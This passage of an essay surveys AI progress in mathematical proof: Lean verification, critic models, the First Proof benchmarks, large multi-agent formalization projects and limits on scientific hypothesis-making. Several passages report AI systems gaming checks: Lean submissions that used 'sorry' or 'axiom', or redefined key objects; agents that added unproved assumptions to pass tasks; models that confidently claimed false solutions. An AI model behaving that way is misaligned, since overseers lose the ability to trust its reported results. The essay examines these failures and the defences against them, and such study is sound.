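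The objection shows that Gangloff hasn't established an architectural limit, but not that models can do what Galois did. The Unique Games code comes closest among the autumn's results, but it is a new code for a purpose that existing codes already served. On the present evidence, the shortfall looks more like a training gap than an architectural limit, because developers reward models for settling questions and seldom for proposing definitions. The October release collected answers to known problems, and Xie chose the most prominent of those, so a new theory was unlikely to appear among them.

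A fairer test would give a model a body of mathematics with no problem to solve, ask it for definitions, and see whether anyone used them, which could take a long time. Galois died in 1832, his main paper wasn't published until 1846, and mathematicians took decades more to absorb it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof from November runs to 17.4 million lines. Nobody has had time to find out whether it contains a three-line definition that people will still use in fifty years.

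## Checking work with tools and proof assistants

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson. A writer who averaged one mistake per million lines would have roughly a 1 in 36 million chance of finishing it without a mistake. Models can produce proofs this long only because Lean rejects bad lines and the model can then replace them.

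### How errors accumulate

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that small errors doom any system that writes one token after another. If each step is right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the result, the result of n steps is right with probability pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 100 steps without error about 37% of the time. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

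The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nobody catches a wrong step. Suppose a checker catches every error and the model may try each step twice. A step now fails only if both attempts are wrong, which has probability 0.01², so the chance of completing 1,000 steps is

$$(1 - 0.01^2)^{1000} \approx 0.90.$$

With three tries per step, it is 99.9%.

This reply also makes strong assumptions. It treats errors as independent, so that a second try is as likely to work as the first. If one step in a thousand is beyond the model however often it tries, the chance of success is at most about 37%. The reply also assumes a perfect checker, and one that misses one error in ten lowers the 90% to about 34%. Finally, it assumes that the statement being proved is the right one, since even a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be useless.

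### A second model as critic

Language models can check proofs written in ordinary language. One model proposes a proof, another model (or a fresh copy of the same one) looks for mistakes, and the first revises. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, work this way on Erdős problems. Castelvecchi reports that they give ChatGPT's proofs back to it to check and have it try again until it finds no errors. Google built a similar verifier into its Aletheia system. These checks are useful, but they still miss many errors and flag some that don't exist.

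Revising a proof until the critic approves it is risky because the critic also approves some wrong proofs. Suppose 10% of a model's proofs are correct, and the critic approves 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then only about 35% of the approved proofs are correct. Revision stops once the critic approves, even if the proof still contains an error the critic missed, and a critic with the same training as the first model may miss the same errors.

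Using several critics helps, provided the scaffold records their verdicts correctly. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro generated two false claims, that it had solved its problem and that a known bound was too weak. Two critics rejected the proof for mathematical reasons. The third call returned a technical error, which the software also recorded as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous. This did no harm in that run, but the same rule would count a technical error as evidence against a correct proof.

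### Checking in Lean

With Lean, the model writes a definition or a lemma and runs it. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, does the checking. If a step fails, Lean reports the line and what remains to be proved, and the model revises its work and tries again. Anthropic's agents used this kind of feedback to produce their proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

An accepted proof establishes only its formal statement, which may not be what someone meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. If someone asks whether a − b = 0 always implies a = b, but formalizes the question using natural numbers, a model can refute the claim with a = 2 and b = 3. Lean will accept the refutation, although the claim is true of ordinary subtraction. Jiang and colleagues therefore separate the kernel's check that the proof is valid from the review needed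 to determine whether the formal statement preserves the intended mathematics, which must be done by someone who knows the subject.

This second review can fall behind. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The website Left to Solve invites people to use their own AI agents on any of 45,232 open problems. According to Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a post on a personal blog, thousands of the machine-accepted submissions still need a human decision, and many have turned out to address the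 wrong question.

Still, Lean leaves people much less to check. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) collects 341 theorems from 24 advanced textbooks and lecture courses, with formal statements written by experts. A reader typically has to understand about 22 lines of definitions beyond the standard library to know what a theorem claims, but doesn't have to read the proof to know that it is valid, because Lean checks it.

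Software also has to guard against shortcuts. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), some submitted Lean proofs relied on commands such as "sorry" and "axiom", which make Lean accept a statement without proof. A model can also redefine a key object so that the theorem becomes trivial. Arnal and colleagues therefore move each finished proof into a clean copy of the problem. One program checks that the statement and definitions are unchanged and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. A second, independently written kernel then checks the proof again.

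In May 2026 the main complaint about Lean was its limited coverage. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi that "there's only a handful of problems you can formalize". Arnal and colleagues chose 341 theorems that go beyond Lean's main library, and by November GPT-6 Astra could prove 281 of them. In 73% of those proofs it wrote new definitions. These definitions help translate mathematics already in textbooks, so they aren't the kind of invention Gangloff has in mind, but they remove much of the obstacle Luong described.

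### First Proof

Mathematicians still write most proofs in ordinary language, and it takes experts to judge them. The best controlled measurement comes from First Proof, the batches of ten unpublished research problems that Tao used as his example of a well-specified claim.

The first batch, in February 2026, was closer to a public experiment. *First Proof* (2026) explains that the organisers posted the problems with encrypted answers and gave anyone a week to work on them. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that in the organisers' own trials models wrote a confident proof for every problem, but only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed. OpenAI believed six of its ten answers were probably right. But its models had received feedback from human experts, and OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems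 people had picked the best of a few attempts.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves. They asked for problems that needed an unusual idea and had a proof of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system, except through a service that retains no data, and not to work for AI companies while the project ran. The organisers then gave several models half an hour on each candidate problem. They dropped one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.

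None of these models solved any of the ten problems that remained. The batch was therefore harder for AI than a random sample of research lemmas would have been, and its scores understate how useful the models are for everyday work. (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which later took the test, wasn't available through the no-retention service and so played no part in the filtering.)

Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty referees graded the answers, with at least two reading each one, and the organisers used animal names to hide which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor if the fix was so routine that the referee wouldn't need to see the solution again. At least one system produced a passing solution to seven of the ten problems. Two others had an answer that looked repairable with substantial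 work. No system made much progress on the last, a problem in metric geometry.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own cost $117 for the whole batch. ProofCouncil, a scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that mostly ran the same model, cost $3,186, and a scaffold from UCLA cost $4,799.

The referees found that the answers often spelled out routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes with only a claim that it was standard or a citation to a paper that didn't contain it. One rejected solution relied on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample. In LeCun's argument, every step is equally risky, but these errors were concentrated in the hardest step. Retrying helps least when a second attempt fails at the same step as the first, which may well happen here.

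First Proof (2026) published the third batch on 14 October, with proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees now scored each answer from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could cost a system more than no answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results, with 0.5 or better counting as correct, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gives the base models:

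| System | Main base model | Correct, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch and cost less, at $1,888 and $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The batches contained different problems, and with only ten in each, a difference of two could be luck. The difference in price between the two systems is clearer, since ProofCouncil spent about 50 times as much as Astra alone to solve two more problems.

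MerLean also ran on Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra alone, so adding a scaffold doesn't guarantee an improvement. Siege gave no answer to five problems and got three of the other five right. Not answering has some value in research, where an expert may spend days finding the mistake in a convincing proof. Humanize, the only entry built on a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and produced no correct answers.

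The referee reports can also help test automatic critics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) selects 16 solutions from the second batch, 13 of which contain errors (24 in total). A critic that rejected every solution would be right about 13 of the 16, so a good test has to measure whether the critic finds the same errors as the referees.

All of First Proof's problems had short proofs that somebody had already found. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, so there was no guarantee that short proofs existed. Models had a budget of up to $300 to settle each problem in Lean, and GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%). In October OpenAI reported results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. According to Leech and colleagues, it claimed to have completely solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of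 all the problems it tried, though these may be easier or harder than the 68 in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

### The same model with and without tools

First Proof compares whole systems. To see what a tool contributes, researchers have to test the same model with and without it. Lawsen's 2025 Tower of Hanoi test was a rough version of this. Models that couldn't reliably list a long series of moves could write a short program that listed them.

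Arnal and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison. On the 230 theorems with a single gap to fill, they first gave each model all the information it needed and asked for the Lean proof in a single attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 1.3%. When the same models could search the library, run Lean and revise their work, they solved 70.9% and 64.3%.

The second condition also gave the models more time, so Arnal and colleagues removed the tools one by one on a fixed set of 72 problems, keeping the $200 budget for each:

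| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All (three runs) | 43–44 | 36–38 |
| No search engine for the library | 44 | 35 |
| No scratchpad for running Lean code | 45 | 36 |
| No full build of the project | 39 | 24 |
| No way of running Lean | 4 | 1 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

The scratchpad and the full build are two ways of running Lean. Either one is more or less enough for Sol, but with neither, the models solve almost nothing. Models without Lean could still reread and edit their files, so extra time can't explain the difference. Luck over repeated attempts can't explain it either, because three full runs together solved only one more problem than the best single run. Access to the textbook proof hardly mattered, since Claude Opus 5 solved 204 of the 341 theorems with it and 200 without it.

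This is an unusually clear example of an affordance gap, because the failure mostly disappeared without any change to the model's weights. But the theorems are textbook material, and a model that can translate a known argument into Lean may still be unable to find a new one.

A computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas exactly, makes a smaller difference. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) tested 15 AI systems on 133 problems drawn from recent research, with and without the algebra program SageMath. Every system did better with SageMath, by 9.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, rising from 67.7% to 75.2%. Qwen 3.7-Max gained the most, from 42.1% to 69.9%, but used 99 times as many tokens with the tool. Some of its improvement may come from working longer, which this experiment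 can't separate from the effect of SageMath.

Kimi 2.7 gained only 1.5 points from the tools, although it called them 1,421 times, the second most of any system. Snopov and Magai attribute this to mistakes in how it used them. Most of Kimi's remaining shortfall looks like a training gap, because the model has the tools but hasn't learned to use them well. *FormalProofBench* (2026) describes a related failure in Lean, where models repeatedly search for lemmas that don't exist. Models that run code more often tend to solve more problems, but the link is modest, and Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot of code and still scored poorly.

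### Measuring a tool in training compute

It is hard to say whether ten points on an algebra test are worth more than ten on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its score with the tool. Then estimate C′, the amount of training compute a model would need to reach the same score without it. The gain is

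$$\mathrm{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Toolformer's developers taught the model, which has 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. The tools therefore helped as much as increasing training compute at least 20-fold, and teaching the model to use them took only about 0.1% of the compute used in its original training. On a mathematics benchmark, a trained verifier that picked the best of 100 candidate answers helped as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, although each answer then took 200 times as much compute to produce.

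These figures describe models that are now very old. Davidson and colleagues derived the figures from other people's published results, so they had little confidence in any single one. The unit also depends heavily on how fast scores rise with training. If ten times the compute would add 20 points to a test score, the average SageMath gain is equivalent to using about three times the compute. If it would add only five points, the same gain is equivalent to using nearly 90 times the compute. Unlike a calculator, which helps only with arithmetic, more training tends to help with nearly everything.

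Compute-equivalent gain is still useful because it shows that one shortfall can be both an affordance gap and a training gap. Developers can remove it with a tool or with more training, and the ratio measures how much more training would match the tool. But training can't always substitute for an affordance. On the cups problem, assuming the standard conjectures, no amount of training can replace a chain of thought once the list is long enough.

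### Work without an automatic check

A proof checker like Lean is fast, inexpensive to run, and rarely accepts an incorrect proof. Much of research has no comparable check. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it. Referees can at least grade how well a proof is written. In the third batch, even ProofCouncil received negative average scores for exposition on a third of its answers.

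A scientific hypothesis is harder still to check. Somebody has to design an experiment, run it and decide whether a negative result comes from a flaw in the hypothesis or in the equipment. Until then, a model can get only critics' opinions, and a person has to decide which ideas deserve a month in the laboratory. The model can be useful, because a scientist may find one good suggestion in a list of ten. But it can't work through hundreds of dependent steps alone, because no reliable check stops an early mistake from spoiling later steps.

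Slow checking is a bigger problem for training. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, with eight attempts at each, requires checking 80,000 answers. Lean can do this automatically. If each check took a month of laboratory work, 100 laboratories working in parallel would need about 67 years.

Developers can train a model to judge proofs, but then they reward whatever that model approves, correct or not. Tao warns that generative AI is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. In the earlier example, the critic approved 95% of correct proofs and only 20% of wrong ones, yet nearly two thirds of the proofs it approved were wrong. If developers used its approval as the reward, training would mostly reinforce wrong proofs.

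The shortage of reliable verdicts is a problem with the training signal, not evidence of an architectural limit. Scientists could reduce the shortage by borrowing First Proof's method and contributing hypotheses they have tested but not yet published. Developers could then reward a model for predicting which hypotheses held up. The supply would be small, however, because First Proof needed about 30 referees to grade each batch of ten problems.

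## Memory, long projects and teams of agents

Lean can check a project of any length, but a model working on it has to keep track of what it has proved and what remains. In July 2025, just after models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Daniel Litt pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. In a comment that Willison (2025) reprinted, Litt named five likely obstacles to AI doing research on its own: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He acknowledged that some or all of them might soon be overcome. He also said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not "clearly on the horizon". The Lean proof that Aaronson described dates from November 2026, sixteen months after Litt's comment.

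### What a model forgets

A mathematician who spends a year on a problem usually becomes better at mathematics. A language model's weights don't change while it works, so it can use a finding only while a record of it is in the context window. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion output tokens. If a window holds a million tokens, that output would fill it 6,000 times. The next project starts with an empty window, so findings carry over only if they were written down.

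Developers make up for this by storing text outside the model. The simplest method is to let the model keep notes in files. According to Noqta, Claude Fable 5 can work for several days using notes in its working directory. Scaffolds also summarise earlier work when the context window fills. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that FormaTheoria, a system from Tsinghua University that translates group theory into Lean, once ran for 9.17 days and went through hundreds of these summaries.

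Repeated summarizing loses information. If each summary has a 99% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 summaries. FormaTheoria therefore also keeps a permanent map of the proof, which includes failed routes so that the system doesn't try them again. Gowers noted that published proofs leave out these failed routes.

Another method is to give parts of the work to subagents with their own context windows, as Claude did when working on the zeta function. The coordinator doesn't have to read thousands of lines of calculation, but it receives only what the subagents put in their reports.

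A shared store of proved statements avoids some of these losses. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps each statement separate from its proof and lets nobody edit a statement after submitting it. An agent may prove a theorem by assuming other statements in the store, including unproved ones, which then become new tasks. Once agents have proved them all, the platform marks the original theorem as proved.

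Their main example is Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Suppose you pick more than half of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube. Huang showed that at least one corner you picked has √n or more neighbours that you also picked. (On an ordinary cube, any five corners include one with at least two neighbours among the other four.) An agent derived the theorem mainly from three statements about matrices:

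- A certain matrix that records which corners are neighbours has the eigenvalues √n and −√n, each 2ⁿ⁻¹ times.
- Deleting rows and the matching columns can lower the largest eigenvalue only so far. If you delete fewer than half, it stays at √n or above.
- Some picked corner has at least as many picked neighbours as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that is left.

The second statement is a standard fact about matrices, and an agent can prove it without knowing anything about cubes. An agent with an empty context window can therefore start work at once. Agents must also describe every statement in ordinary language, so that others can search for it and reuse it.

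### The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind Prove2Me, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work.

In a new run using Prove2Me that began on 7 August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude proved about 30,300 theorems in 11 days. The final proof uses about 29,500 of them and has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library. The tree of statements was the agents' common memory, because any agent could query it for statements that were still unproved and ready to work on.

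According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. They offered encouragement and sometimes set priorities. One instruction from Tianyi Peng, the researcher who led the project, was "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Deciding what to do next is part of planning, so even brief instructions may have helped a lot.

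The agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma based on a general argument. Another agent worked out a specific case and found a counterexample, so the team did not try to prove the lemma.

Agents also reused earlier work well. On the tenth day, one of them took just over two hours to finish a step that another had expected to take weeks, mostly because a proof it had already written contained the hard part. The team often overestimated how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, and the agents finished it that evening. They may have overestimated because nearly all the estimates in their training data describe human work.

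In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run with a newer model and 1,000 agents. This time the agents had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to steer them. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first run, or about two million per agent. They claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work in an ordinary shared database. One agent led the other 999, and the software reminded it 19 times how much time remained.

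The agents in the second run started with a list of 60 statements, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, and with 47 lemmas from the August proof. Much of the planning was therefore done before they began, so the run doesn't show that a stronger model can organise such a project from nothing.

### The classification of finite simple groups

In October the company Axiom Math finished a larger project, a formal proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The three runs compare as follows:

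| | Fermat, August | Fermat, November | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Shared record | Tree of statements | Database and code repository | Roadmap and task list |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional priorities | None | Throughout |

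The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) that Axiom's staff had to intervene several times. They began with a roadmap of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Early on, agents often made a task easier by adding an unproved assumption. Lean accepted the results because they followed from the assumption, and Axiom later had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them.

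On 13 October the agents wrote code all day but completed only one task. The remaining tasks were so large that the agents could keep proving things without knowing whether they were getting closer to the goal. Better storage wouldn't have helped with this planning problem, because the agents had lost none of their results. Staff solved it by breaking the tasks into smaller ones and requiring the agents to explain how the pieces would fit together.

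The agents also found mistakes in the literature. In 1986 John Walter assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups always produces a group in the same family, but an agent found a counterexample. The theorem Walter was proving is still true, but Axiom needed another way to prove it. It consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and agents then proved a new result that filled the gap. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that didn't need the new result.

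The agents had human proofs to follow for both theorems. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks we can learn a lot about formalization from Claude's proof but nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. That may be slightly overstated, since human proofs skip many steps and the agents had to work out thousands of intermediate statements. But they could rely on a proof existing and had a rough outline of it. Someone working on an open problem has neither, so the two projects test endurance far more than invention.

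### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures endurance more generally. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the researchers observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. They then fitted a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time a person needs, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

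$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the time a person takes, β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time.

According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but reached 80% success only on tasks of 25 minutes or less. These two figures give a β of about 0.81. With that β, the curve predicts 26% success on tasks that take a person eight hours and 9% on those that take forty.

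If GPT-5 had run the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, as in LeCun's argument, it would have succeeded on 80% of 44-minute tasks. It failed short tasks more often than a constant risk would predict, which suggests that something besides length also makes tasks hard.

Horizons have grown quickly. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with David Rein of METR, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly eight times as long, although METR changed its set of tasks in the meantime. The article also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The new tasks come from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,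 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Four of Litt's five obstacles have therefore shrunk, though not equally, and mostly on work that a computer can check. Long context is no longer a serious barrier when a project divides into pieces that agents can store and look up. Consistency is less of an obstacle when Lean rejects every invalid step. Long-term planning has improved, but Axiom's stalled day shows that agents still sometimes need people to help with it. The lack of training data is less of a problem where models can generate and check their own attempts, but good records of how research unfolds over several years are still scarce.

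Unclear rewards remain an obstacle. METR's update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that in earlier work, agents' scores dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

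The same gap appears in office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### One agent or many

A thousand agents can read and write far more than one, but they have to keep one another informed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate well when each can treat the others as tools, with clear inputs and outputs. They do worse when they have to treat one another as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Prove2Me suits agents because the input, a Lean statement, and the output, an accepted proof, are both very clear.

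Anthropic also had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026) gives the figures for one model. Agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using about 6.5 million. However, about half of the team's discoveries were outside the main directories, where the separate agents had not been told to look. Within the same directories, both groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so the main benefit of coordination was that the team looked in different places.

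Teams did worse when each agent held part of the information needed for a decision. Even the best groups picked the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the information. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that shared a resource, such as a budget, but each worked for a different user. In all four settings, the group got a worse result than one agent serving everyone. Research groups, whose members often hold different pieces of evidence and want different things, may resemble the groups in these tests more than the Fermat project.

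More agents can also just cost more. An earlier project used 30,000 agent runs and about $100,000 of computing to formalize a textbook in 130,000 lines of Lean. Six agents on Prove2Me, using two consumer subscriptions that Chen and colleagues price at $400, wrote 151,000 lines for a different textbook. They warn that the two prices aren't comparable and that the second project used newer models, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the saving came from the platform.

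### Whether notes can replace experience

Notes and shared stores can record a lemma or a failed route, but they don't make a model more skilled, because a skill is hard to write down. In 2025 Patel compared the models' situation to a saxophone class in which each student gets one attempt and the next has to play from written notes about what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. Gowers's "nose" may be a similar skill, since mathematicians develop it through years of failed attempts and often can't explain it. A note also helps only if the model retrieves it, whereas practice can change how someone sees a problem before they know what is relevant.

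Defenders of the current approach can reply that models get their practice during training. Reinforcement learning gives a model far more attempts than any person could make, and the next version can learn from projects that the last one worked on. The August Fermat run also shows that a team can finish a very large project without changing its agents' weights. But the store preserved theorems, and it is unclear how much judgement it can pass on. Chen and colleagues themselves consider it an open question how agents can exchange lessons so that they keep learning.

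Some failures on long projects look more like poor judgement than poor memory. METR (2026) judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. A researcher might learn from experience to choose better, but the model could also have chosen better with the information it already had. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially stronger than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development.

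Developers could update a model's weights as it works, so that it learns on the job. Nothing in the transformer architecture prevents this. In practice, though, an update can damage other abilities, as ProRL's training did on a few competition problems.

Researchers could test how far notes can replace this learning by putting the same model through a series of ten related projects three times. They would delete its notes after each project in the first run, keep them in the second, and update the model's weights from its own records in the third. The lack of experience would be an affordance gap if keeping notes worked as well as updating the weights, and a training gap if only updating the weights helped.

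### Thinking without a prompt

Gwern's other explanation for the lack of discoveries was that models don't think unless prompted. People sometimes notice a connection while doing something else, and Gwern's loop of randomly paired concepts is meant to help models find such connections too.

The zeta work gives some support to this, since the coordinator ignored the decisive obstacle until Sumner asked for more ideas. A person might have kept returning to it. This part of the problem is an affordance gap, because software can easily prompt for more ideas on a schedule, much as it reminded the lead agent in the second Fermat run to keep going.

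Other results from 2026 suggest that a model can find a surprising connection without idle thought. The model that refuted the unit distance conjecture found the link to algebraic number theory while working on a problem someone had given it. Gwern's loop might matter more for finding questions that nobody has asked.

Running it would take a large but feasible amount of compute. A store of 10,000 concepts contains about 50 million pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair, examining all of them would take 50 billion tokens, about eight times the output of the August Fermat run.

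Choosing among the results would be harder. Suppose one pair in a million leads to a valuable idea, so the whole store contains 50 such pairs. A critic that recognised all 50 but also approved 1% of the worthless pairs would let through about 500,000 worthless ones, and only about one in 10,000 of the pairs it approved would be valuable. Lean could remove the false theorems, but not the uninteresting ones.

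## Forming hypotheses and running experiments in science

To explain a surprising observation, a scientist has to think of the right explanation and then test it. A language model can fail at either step. If it never thinks of the explanation, access to a laboratory won't help. If it does but can't run an experiment, it has no way to pick that explanation out from a dozen wrong ones. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, believes that models already fail at the first step and that more text wouldn't help.

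### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, divides inference into the three kinds that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described. Peirce explained them with a bag of beans:

- Deduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans come from the bag, so these beans are white.
- Induction: these beans come from the bag, and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are probably white.
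- Abduction: all the beans in the bag are white, and these beans are white, so they probably came from the bag.

Unlike deduction, induction and abduction don't guarantee their conclusions. Abduction infers a cause that nobody observed, which in physics may be a new law. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that gives a new theory its axioms. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that they can do one kind of abduction, which is picking the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. He doesn't think they can invent a cause for which language has no template yet.

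His evidence is the history of general relativity. Objects of different weights fall at the same rate because two kinds of mass happen to be equal. Inertial mass, mᵢ, measures how strongly an object resists acceleration, and gravitational mass, m_g, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. If a is the acceleration of a falling object and g the strength of gravity, then

$$m_i a = m_g g,$$

so a = g whenever the two masses are the same. By Einstein's time, experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gave no reason for it. In 1907 it struck Einstein that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space. Whatever the physicist lets go of seems to fall, and everything falls at the same rate, just as on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally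 the same thing, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

Einstein took eight more years to complete general relativity. By 1912 he had inferred that gravity bends light and slows clocks. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann then searched the geometry of curved spaces for suitable equations. In 1913 they came very close, but rejected the right candidate because they wrongly believed that it didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein defended worse equations for two years before he returned to the earlier approach, and he presented the final equations on 25 November 1915.

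Zahavy thinks a current model, given Einstein's assumptions, could do much of this later work, including finding the mistake of 1913, but couldn't have supplied the assumptions itself. Newton's theory predicted nearly everything correctly, so a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to learn from. The one known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Adding a planet is a much smaller change than devising a new account of space and time. Deduction couldn't have produced the assumptions either, because it has to start from axioms.

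In Zahavy's view, Einstein made the jump by imagining a physical sensation, which a model that knows falling only through text can't do. He therefore proposes training systems in simulated worlds where they can act. A video generator shows an apple falling because apples fall in its training videos, but in an interactive world such as Google DeepMind's Genie, an agent might one day cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. In February 2026, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said that the worlds made by Genie 3 stay coherent for only a minute, according to a transcript of the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat* (2026).

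### Whether the jump needs a body

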